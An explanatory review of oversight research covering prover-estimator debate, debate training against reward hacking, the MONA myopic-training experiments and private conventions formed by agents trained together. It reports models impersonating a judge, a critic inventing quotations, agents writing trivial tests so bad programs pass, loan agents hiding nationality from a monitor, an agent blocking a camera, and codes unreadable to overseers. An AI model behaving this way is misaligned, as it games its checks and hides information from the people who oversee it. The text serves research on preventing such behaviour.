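In recursive debate, a challenger who correctly says that one of ten claims is wrong, but can't tell which, gets no credit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol that does give credit for this. The first model, now called the *prover*, splits the claims and chooses which subclaim to pursue. The second, the *estimator*, only assigns probabilities.

A debate with d levels of splitting runs as follows, where ρ is a number of at least 1 that describes how fragile the argument is, and k counts down from d to 0:

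1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. The prover earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim, pₖ, is too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0). It then splits the claim into q subclaims, with a rule M that combines their answers into a verdict on the claim.
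3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to all the subclaims. It can therefore express "exactly one of these is false".
4. A random draw from that distribution gives a set of answers, z. The prover earns a × (M(z) − pₖ)/ρᵏ, and the estimator loses the same amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue. The estimator's probability for it becomes pₖ₋₁, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
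6. At the last level, a person judges the claim, and the human verdict (1 or 0) takes the place of M(z).

Step 4 checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. If the estimator assigned a claim a probability of 90% and then assigns its subclaims probabilities that imply 60%, a prover that labeled the 90% "too high" gains the difference on average. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level and are largest at the human verdict.

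In the example with 1,000 claims, the estimator correctly gives the prover's wrong answer a probability of 0, so the prover earns nothing in step 1. For the ten subclaims, the estimator assumes that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with its first estimate and gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover pursues, the estimator spreads the remaining doubt evenly over the next ten, giving each a probability of 99%, and a final claim gets 99.9%. If the prover disputes this as too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other one, so on average it earns nothing and the estimator wins without finding the false claim.

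This is why the estimator doesn't have to know the truth. The prover gains from an error only if it can tell which way the error goes. If it can't distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the correct answers, on average over the questions asked, it can't gain from them. In an obfuscated argument, the prover doesn't know where the flaw is, so if it uses the tactic that defeated the challenger, it doesn't know which way to bet.

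### Stability and the two guarantees

The estimator can also attack honest arguments by doubting each of their subclaims a little. If a claim needs ten subclaims to be true and the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false, those chances can add up to a 100% chance that the claim fails. The theory therefore requires that small errors about subclaims have only a limited effect on the claim above them.

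Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be a random set of answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε. A decomposition is ρ-stable at a claim if, for every ε above 0 and every distribution of z′ that meets this limit,

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε.

This is the corrected definition from the July 2026 version of the paper. It has a single parameter, ρ, although the introduction still refers to "(ε, ρ)-stability". It applies to errors of every size, however they are correlated. Covering correlated errors matters because the estimator gives a joint distribution and can correlate its uncertainty in whatever way does the most damage.

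The iron report illustrates this with a smaller version of an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that iron helps, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning two of the eight leaves six out of twelve, which is not a majority. An estimator that always marks two of the eight, chosen at random, as false is wrong about each with probability 1/4 and about the claim every time, so ρ is 4. For a claim that requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ would be 10. The 1,000-claim argument has this second structure at every level, as do many mathematical proofs.

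Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- *Completeness.* If the decomposition is ρ-stable and the prover can answer every subclaim in it correctly, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- *Soundness.* For every prover strategy there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets larger.

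Soundness does not require stability. An honest prover may lose the debate if its argument is unstable, but instability doesn't let a dishonest prover win. But some correct arguments become useless for training. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256. With ρ = 10 it is 1/10,000, so an honest argument that needs all 1,000 claims to be true still gives a very weak training signal.

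Developers might make an argument more stable by collecting many pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote. The protocol removes the need to locate a hidden flaw, but safety in this case still requires the pieces of evidence to meet the independent-errors condition, which the protocol doesn't check.

The estimator also has to be larger than the prover. The bound on its size is proportional to q × 2³ᑫ × d²/η² times the length of the question, and with ten subclaims, 2³ᑫ is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant. But the advantage over random search comes from ρ being well below q, which requires a fair number of subclaims at each level.

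### What training would have to achieve

Soundness guarantees that a good enough estimator exists for each prover. The proof constructs one by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them whenever a test built from the prover's strategy distinguishes them from the true answers. A limited number of corrections is enough, so the resulting estimator is fairly small. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the algorithm "cannot be run", so ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way.

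A second theorem describes where training should end up. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, knowing that a follower will choose the best reply. With the prover as leader, every approximate equilibrium has a prover that answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error allowance. The theorem requires that stability and the prover's ability to answer the subclaims each fail on at most a share ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where d is the number of levels. For ρ = 4, three levels and a guarantee of 90% accuracy, each may fail on at most one question in 12,800.

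The theorem assumes this equilibrium but does not prove that training reaches it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against a near-best reply. They add that developers could use the prover's average reward to tell whether training had worked. That test is unreliable if the estimator is weak, because a dishonest prover can then also earn a high reward.

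Beth Barnes replied to the post that introduced the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. Her caution seems right, because an estimator may exist that training cannot find. *Prover-Estimator Debate* also leaves open whether debaters could hide information in the subclaims, which would breach the closed interface.

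### Experiments that train models by debate

Only one experiment here, from Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), trains models on the prover-estimator protocol. Guan and Hou used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, and questions about long passages. They followed the advice on timing by updating the estimator at every step and the prover at every fifth step. They also gave the estimator more help than the theory does, by training it on another model's verdicts for individual subclaims.

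Training still failed. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was negative or close to zero. In a sample debate with a larger model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that small scale doesn't fully explain it. But their prover had barely changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show training corrupting a decomposition that worked. Their debates were also shallow and did not test for obfuscation. The result shows that the right rewards do not guarantee learning, but it gives little evidence about what a capable prover would learn.

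Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when they judged debates between models trained to win them. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy.

The strongest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, writing one short critique and earning reward if the judge rejected the solution. Neither version used the correct answers for training.

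The baseline model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6%, and a model trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%.

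Kenton and colleagues tested whether the two roles had stabilised by pairing each with earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both improved at first, then levelled off at or before about 40% of training, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies to counter each other. This gives some support to the equilibrium assumption, but the plateau may not be the equilibrium in the theorem.

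The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to be an "Honest Broker" did not change what it learned, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. It invented quotations when it faced a deliberately weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will usually produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the designers restrict it.

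The theorem goes further and assumes that the human judges the last claim correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, without training the debaters. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy in choosing between two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges had to decide the original question, whereas recursion is supposed to leave them an easier one. For the theorem's assumption to hold, the last claim would have to be much easier, because people's accuracy after reading a debate was not far above the 50% they would get by guessing.

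### When only one side learns

Barnes and Christiano's debaters found obfuscation without any training, by thinking about the rules. The original fault was therefore in the design, because recursive debate rewards a debater for splitting the argument in a way that hides the mistake from everyone. Training makes this fault more dangerous because it searches for whatever wins.

Two smaller results from Kenton and colleagues help to separate the effects of learning from those of design. In one, there was no critic, and the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check one easy piece at a time. This is a simple form of decomposition in which the trained model chooses the pieces. Accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and eventually fell faster. In the other, a preliminary trial, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. The benefit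 appeared when the critic was trained alongside the solver.

A decomposition can fail when the component that makes the split learns but the component that checks it does not. In this experiment, letting both learn kept the judge reliable. This result counts against the view that any adaptation undermines oversight by decomposition, and supports the narrower claim that a design can withstand learning if the checking component also learns and the designers limit how that component can win.

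The evidence for that claim comes from single-critique debates about problems whose answers a program can check. The solver and critic also shared weights, so they may share blind spots, and obfuscation relies on flaws that neither can see. The theory suggests that an estimator could handle such flaws in stable arguments. To test this, developers would need to train capable models on deep arguments with hidden mistakes. Guan and Hou recommend doing so only after the estimator and prover have learned to play the simpler game.

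## Rewarding one step at a time: the MONA experiments

Debate gives one model a reason to expose a bad split made by another. Developers can also try to remove the reason for making a bad split. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried this at Google DeepMind with single agents that work in several steps. Each step is a subtask that an overseer scores, and the same model carries out all of them. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model is trained to maximize only the current step's score, and the overseer considers the step's later consequences when scoring it.

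### How later reward reaches an earlier step

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. When a task has several steps, training normally credits each action with the reward it earns directly and the rewards that come later. A chess program can learn this way that a sacrifice is worth making. *Every Step Counts* (2026) applies the same method to agents that write database queries, passing the final reward back to every earlier step, with less going to steps further from the end.

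In symbols, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state sᵢ that gives the highest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here r is the reward for a step, E is the average over everything that might follow, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA looks for the action that gives the highest value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

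where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. What actually happens after step i has no effect on the score for step i.

Farquhar and colleagues designed this rule to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the developers do not want. It is multi-step when the high reward requires at least two steps. An overseer who checks one step at a time may approve every step. The separate incentives condition fails because an early step earns reward for what it makes possible later.

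Process supervision, which scores every step, does not prevent this by itself. If training still maximises the sum of the scores, the agent learns to take steps that look good and set up a high reward later.

### Two plans

Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program, and its score for the second step depends on how many of those tests the program passes. The agent can write thorough tests or weak ones that almost any program would pass. The overseer finds the weak tests slightly less useful but doesn't see that they will let a bad program score well.

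| Plan | Approval of the tests | Later reward for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Thin tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If later rewards count in full, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the thin tests, by 1.8 to 1.5. MONA compares only the approvals, so it favours the thorough tests, by 1.0 to 0.8. Discounting later rewards would also favour the thorough tests, but only with γ below 0.4, and a developer who doesn't know about the trick can't know that threshold.

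MONA also works with smaller differences in the overseer's ratings. Ordinary training would favour the thorough tests only if the overseer rated the thin ones below 0.5, which is unlikely if they look only slightly worse. Under MONA, any rating below 1.0 for the thin tests is enough. But if the overseer gives both plans 1.0, training favours neither, and the outcome depends on what the model already tends to do.

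### Writing tests, then the program

The first of the three MONA environments follows this pattern. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a solution. A frozen copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The solution's score was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length, and this score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. The agent already solved such problems too well for training to show any improvement, so they told it that it was a "bad programmer".

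The baseline agent had the same rewards but was trained in the ordinary way. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same value. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse programs, as judged by good tests that the agents had never seen. The MONA agents also tried easy tests during training, but did not learn to rely on them.

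The model, the task and the rewards were the same, so neither a shared blind spot nor an awkward task can explain the difference. A badly designed test score made the trick possible, but the agent learned it only when the reward for the program counted toward the step that wrote the tests.

The result depends on the overseer more than it first appears. In Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the lead researchers, Daniel Filan pointed out that trivial tests are correct, so they should earn full marks under MONA too. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests was probably somewhat biased towards fuller ones, despite its instructions, and that the team had never tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers this bias a fair imitation of a person who can't judge the tests well but finds ten identical ones odd. That seems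 reasonable, but it means the experiment tested the case where one plan gets an approval of 1.0 and the other 0.8, not the case where both get 1.0.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit inside one step. For example, some agents wrote programs that simply listed the expected answer to each test. The separate length penalty discouraged this.

### Loan decisions

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A frozen model penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

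Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored well above it. Both kept the penalty for mentioning nationality below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly moved. The ordinary agents' summaries had therefore conveyed the applicant's nationality in a form the monitor did not detect.

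In another run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality openly. It still kept nationality out of the text and signalled it indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The hidden signal could therefore arise without pressure from the monitor, and a developer could not have prevented it just by removing the penalty.

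The researchers also gave the summaries to a frozen model and let it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did almost as well as the agent, which suggests that the summaries were swaying any reader. Later the frozen model's performance fell and the agent did much better, so the agent's second step had apparently learned to read signals that the frozen model could not. The size of this gap is weak evidence by itself, because the MONA agents had a similar gap, about 50% of their reward, from learning to make better decisions based on neutral summaries. The test that changed the nationality is stronger evidence.

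### The blocked camera

The third environment is a game on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, for up to 50 moves. The developers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole.

To simulate approval, Farquhar and colleagues trained a separate, well-behaved agent to push in only one box. They based their approval of each move on the expected reward if this agent took over afterwards. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because this agent would not go on to push in a second box.

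This environment let them vary how many moves ahead training looked, from one to 50. Agents trained to look one move ahead behaved as intended, but those trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera. With random errors added to the approval, training had to look further ahead to produce a competent agent, which narrowed the safe range. Lindner recalled that roughly five to 15 moves still worked. When blocking the camera required more boxes, and so more moves, training could safely look further ahead.

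Farquhar and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data DeepMind released. The ordinary agents blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time, and did what the developers wanted 7.7% of the time. For the MONA agents, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath took these figures from the original runs, so they confirm the published result but do not replicate it.

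In another test, DeepMind's researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop. MONA therefore removes the reward for using the trick, as well as keeping an agent from discovering it.

### What the overseer's approval can depend on

The overseer has to judge whether a step seems useful without seeing how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with the loan applications. They had a frozen model make the decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as the approval instead of the overseer's rating. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that signalled nationality to the frozen model. Freezing the model did not prevent this, because the agent could still learn how to influence it.

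A prediction market would have a similar weakness. Traders who noticed the signal in a summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the price was high. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and scores it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

Filan raised a harder objection, which he credited to a 2020 post by Richard Ngo. Overseers who only imagine the future can be misled by what they imagine. For example, an overseer might read the first paragraph of an AI's book, expect the book to sell well and approve, without realising that it will sell well as propaganda. Lindner agreed that a bad plan could earn the most approval in this way, but thought training was unlikely to find one.

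The danger arises when an overseer foresees the good result but not the bad way the agent will reach it. Lindner could think of few realistic cases. Filan suggested an agent that hands a goal to a company or another program, where the overseer can tell that the goal will be met but not how. This case is fairly realistic, since an orchestrator does much the same whenever it gives a subtask to a subagent.

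In practice, overseers will often be trained models. Heath tested this by using two simple classifiers to give approval, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so this doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

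### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the reward the expert would expect to collect from that point on. The agent does not have to copy the expert, because recognising a good step is usually easier than thinking of one. But it has no incentive to take steps whose value the overseer can't see.

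Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this example was too pessimistic because commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some openings that AI discovered are harder to appreciate, but even those often make sense after looking about ten moves ahead. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur, which would directly measure the loss in performance.

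Looking further ahead usually improves performance, but it can also make it worse. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that considers only one step takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that considers two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example like this to explain why they can't prove that a shorter horizon rules out a given class of reward hacks. An agent can also carry out the first half of a reward hack by chance, because that half looks good on its own.

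Research on other kinds of agents shows how poor step scores can harm training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model was trained to edit video using scores for its individual turns and for the result. After the 30th update, its turn scores kept rising while its result scores fell. The researchers suspect that it overused behaviour that earned high turn scores, such as inspecting its work, and ran out of turns. Phasing out the turn scores early solved most of the problem. The average result on three types of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on results alone. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) recommends giving credit for steps only when the whole task succeeds, so that agents can't exploit the step scores.

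This is nearly the opposite of MONA's advice, but both can be right. Final results are a useful correction when the developer can measure them reliably. MONA is for tasks where earlier steps can corrupt the final measurement, as the easy tests did. A developer who trusts neither the step scores nor the final result gets little help from either approach.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking in them. The team had also hoped for more realistic demonstrations, and Lindner conceded that nobody would build a coding agent the way their experiment did. Their only environment with two separate agents was a series of auctions, and its results were inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices, but the bidders tried this and went back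 to competing. Bidders trained with MONA also competed, but there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Links that form without later reward

Five years before MONA, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) described the same problem in systems that affect their own future inputs. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its readers better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Developers often rely on short-sighted training to avoid rewarding the second option. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden when the system behaves as if it did not exist. They showed that some training methods cause systems to act on the incentive even when every reward covers only the present.

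In their test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore never cooperate, and with simple training it almost never did. But with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, agents cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, even though γ, the weight on future rewards, was zero.

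This happened because the agent usually repeated its last move. It mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected just after defecting, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked at least as good as defecting, even though defecting always earned more in the current round.

Selection between agents had a similar effect. In population-based training, developers train many agents at once and regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each agent ignored the future, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher and were copied more often. In a simulated news service, population-based training changed readers' interests faster and more than ordinary training. A developer who trains several MONA agents and keeps the one with the best final results could bring back the link between steps in the same way.

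Krueger and colleagues tried moving agents between copies of the environment, so that a different agent collected the later benefit. This mostly worked in the game, although in one setting agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news service.

A model may also plan ahead without being rewarded for it. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes short-sighted training from short-sighted thinking, which the training does not guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues likewise warn that a model with goals of its own might pursue a multi-step trick that its training never encouraged.

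In the loan application experiment, the two steps may be linked in a simpler way. Filan suggested that a summary could carry accidental traces of the applicant's nationality just because the model had read it. MONA would not reward the first step for leaving these traces, but it would reward the second step for using them. Lindner thought stronger training might make this happen. An overseer who relied on the training rule would miss it, but changing the nationality and running the agent again could reveal it.

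## Game-playing agents trained together and the conventions they form

In the MONA experiments, a single model carried out every step, so developers could cut the link between steps by changing that model's reward. When several models train on a joint reward, each also adapts to the others. Together they can settle on a private convention, giving messages a shared meaning that an outside reader doesn't know. Researchers have measured this most carefully with small networks that play games, because these setups let them score a team exactly and pair players from different training runs.

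### When the surroundings learn too

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a learner's environment follows fixed rules. In a maze, a left turn at a given junction leads to the same corridor throughout training, so the learner can estimate the value of turning left by averaging over all its attempts. If a second learner shares the maze, that average mixes results from many past versions of the second learner. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

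The standard training method in 2016 stored an agent's past experience and trained on random samples of it. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues turned this off for agents that learned by trial and error, because the other agents' learning could make stored experience "obsolete and misleading".

An overseer's test results for one component can go out of date in the same way while its partner is still learning.

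### Four facts and four words

The simplest setting for studying conventions is the Lewis signalling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a version in which a speaker sees an image and sends a message, and a listener uses the message to pick that image out of a set. Both earn a reward if the listener picks correctly. The designers supply a list of words without meanings, and the agents have to develop the meanings during training.

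Suppose the searcher and the summariser play a small version of this game. Each study has one of four equally common findings: iron helped, iron harmed, iron had no effect, or the result was unclear. The searcher sees the finding and sends one of four words, "helped", "harmed", "none" or "unclear". The summariser sees only the word and records a finding. Both get a reward of 1 if the record is correct.

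There are 24 ways to give each finding its own word (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and ordinary English is one of them. The summariser can recover every finding from any of these codes, so the joint reward is the same for all 24 and does not favour English. Networks that start with random weights will settle on whichever code they happen to favour early in training.

A pair trained together scores 100%. If the searcher from one run is paired with the summariser from another, and each run was equally likely to produce any of the codes, they agree on one of the four findings on average. They therefore score 25%, the same as guessing. They agree on no findings in 9 of the 24 cases, on one finding in 8 cases, on two in 6 cases, and on all four in only one case. An overseer who reads the words at face value also scores 25% on average, because they are in the same position as a summariser from another run whose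 code happens to be English.

The overseer could work out the code. If it knows the true finding and the word used for one study, six codes remain possible. A second study with a different finding reduces these to two, and a third identifies the code. Checking the searcher alone would also reveal a problem, because the searcher would be using "harmed" for studies in which iron helped. Local checks therefore work well against a code that replaces the ordinary meaning of words, but much less well against one that keeps the ordinary meaning and adds further information.

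### Codes that agents invented

Foerster and colleagues showed that neural networks could develop codes for tasks with many steps. One task was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch, which the prisoner may flip. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have visited the room, and they lose if the announcement is wrong.

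Learning a code by trial and error is difficult because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver knows what to do with it. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second method, in which one agent's network sent numbers directly to another's during training. When the receiver made an error, the correction passed back through this connection and adjusted the sender. After training, the agents could send only single bits. With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 games. With four prisoners, agents that had separate networks and learned by trial and error did no better than agents with no switch.

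The researchers decoded the three-prisoner strategy from 1,000 games. From the third day on, the position of the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited the room. In an earlier paper, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), the same group trained some agents with a working switch and others with the switch disabled. The agents with a working switch began to perform better after about 3,500 games, which shows when they began to communicate.

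A code of one bit in a familiar riddle is easy to read. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether codes in a slightly richer game would resemble language. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. The other had to find out two of these attributes by asking questions over two rounds. The agents earned near-perfect rewards in training under every set of rules, but the codes differed greatly:

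- With 64 words each, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of words. The agents succeeded on only 25.6% of objects they had not seen in training.
- With three words for questions and 12 for answers, enough for one word per attribute and one per value, the agents still didn't use them that way. The answering agent's second word had no meaning without the first.
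- With only four words for answers, and no memory of the previous round, the words acquired stable meanings. One question word always asked about colour, and the same answer to it always meant blue.

The reward therefore did not indicate whether a person could read the agents' code. Taking away spare words and memory made the code easier to read, but a designer can hardly do that outside a small game, in a system that has to write reports.

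Vanderplaetse and colleagues automate some of the decoding. Their program groups messages by a known property of the images, such as shape, and looks for positions where the word is always the same within a group but not across all groups. Someone has to choose the properties first, so the program can miss a meaning nobody thought to look for.

### Hanabi, with partners from another run

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend one of a limited number of hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The game ends after three wrongly played cards, and under the usual scoring the team then gets zero points.

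In signalling games, players send messages through a separate channel. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed Hanabi as a test for AI, notes that players of that game communicate through their moves. A hint that a card is green has a literal meaning, but if two players have an understanding that they point out a colour only when the card is safe to play, the hint also means "play this card".

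To find out how much a team relies on such understandings, researchers compare self-play, in which players from the same run play together, with cross-play, in which they come from different runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) give the definition in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* If A and B are two-player teams from different runs, and J is a pair's average score, then

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

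where A₁ is the first player of team A, B₂ is the second player of team B, and so on. A large gap between self-play and cross-play means that the players depend on conventions specific to their run.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured this gap in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The first was SAD, at the time the leading way to train Hanabi agents. The others were SAD plus other-play (their own method), SAD plus a side task of predicting which cards were safe to play or discard, and SAD plus both.

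| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the side task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who tested only teams that had trained together would have seen almost no difference between the methods. In one failing pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

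The score of 2.52 overstates the effect of separate training, because the 12 agents had four different network designs as well as different random starting points. A self-play agent from earlier work scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in their starting point, though Hu and colleagues had picked it for its good cross-play. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents of a single design with a standard method and ordinary settings. Pairs scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, while teams of four scored 24.59 and 0.31.

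### How other-play removes arbitrary conventions

Other-play relies on the fact that parts of a game can be relabelled without changing it. Swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi makes no difference to the rules or the score. During training, each agent therefore sees the colours under its own random relabelling. If φ is a relabelling, and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, training looks for the strategies with the highest average value of

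J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the relabellings. A convention such as "red means discard" stops working, because the partner may see the same card as blue. A convention that treats all colours alike survives.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a simple game to show how conventions formed in training can fail with a new partner. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but with a partner trained separately in the same way, they match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Agents trained with other-play choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out, and they earn 0.9 with anyone who reasons the same way.

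In the game with four findings and four words, no word stands out. If training relabels the words separately for the searcher and the summariser, the summariser in effect hears a random word, and the pair scores 25%. Other-play has removed the private code, but also the communication. An agent can communicate with a stranger only through something that already has a meaning for both of them.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Agents trained together used the light. When the researchers mixed agents from ten training runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10, because agents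 from some runs used the light for dogs and agents from others used it for cats. Agents trained with the paper's new method gave up the 5 points to show Bob the pet, and always scored 5.

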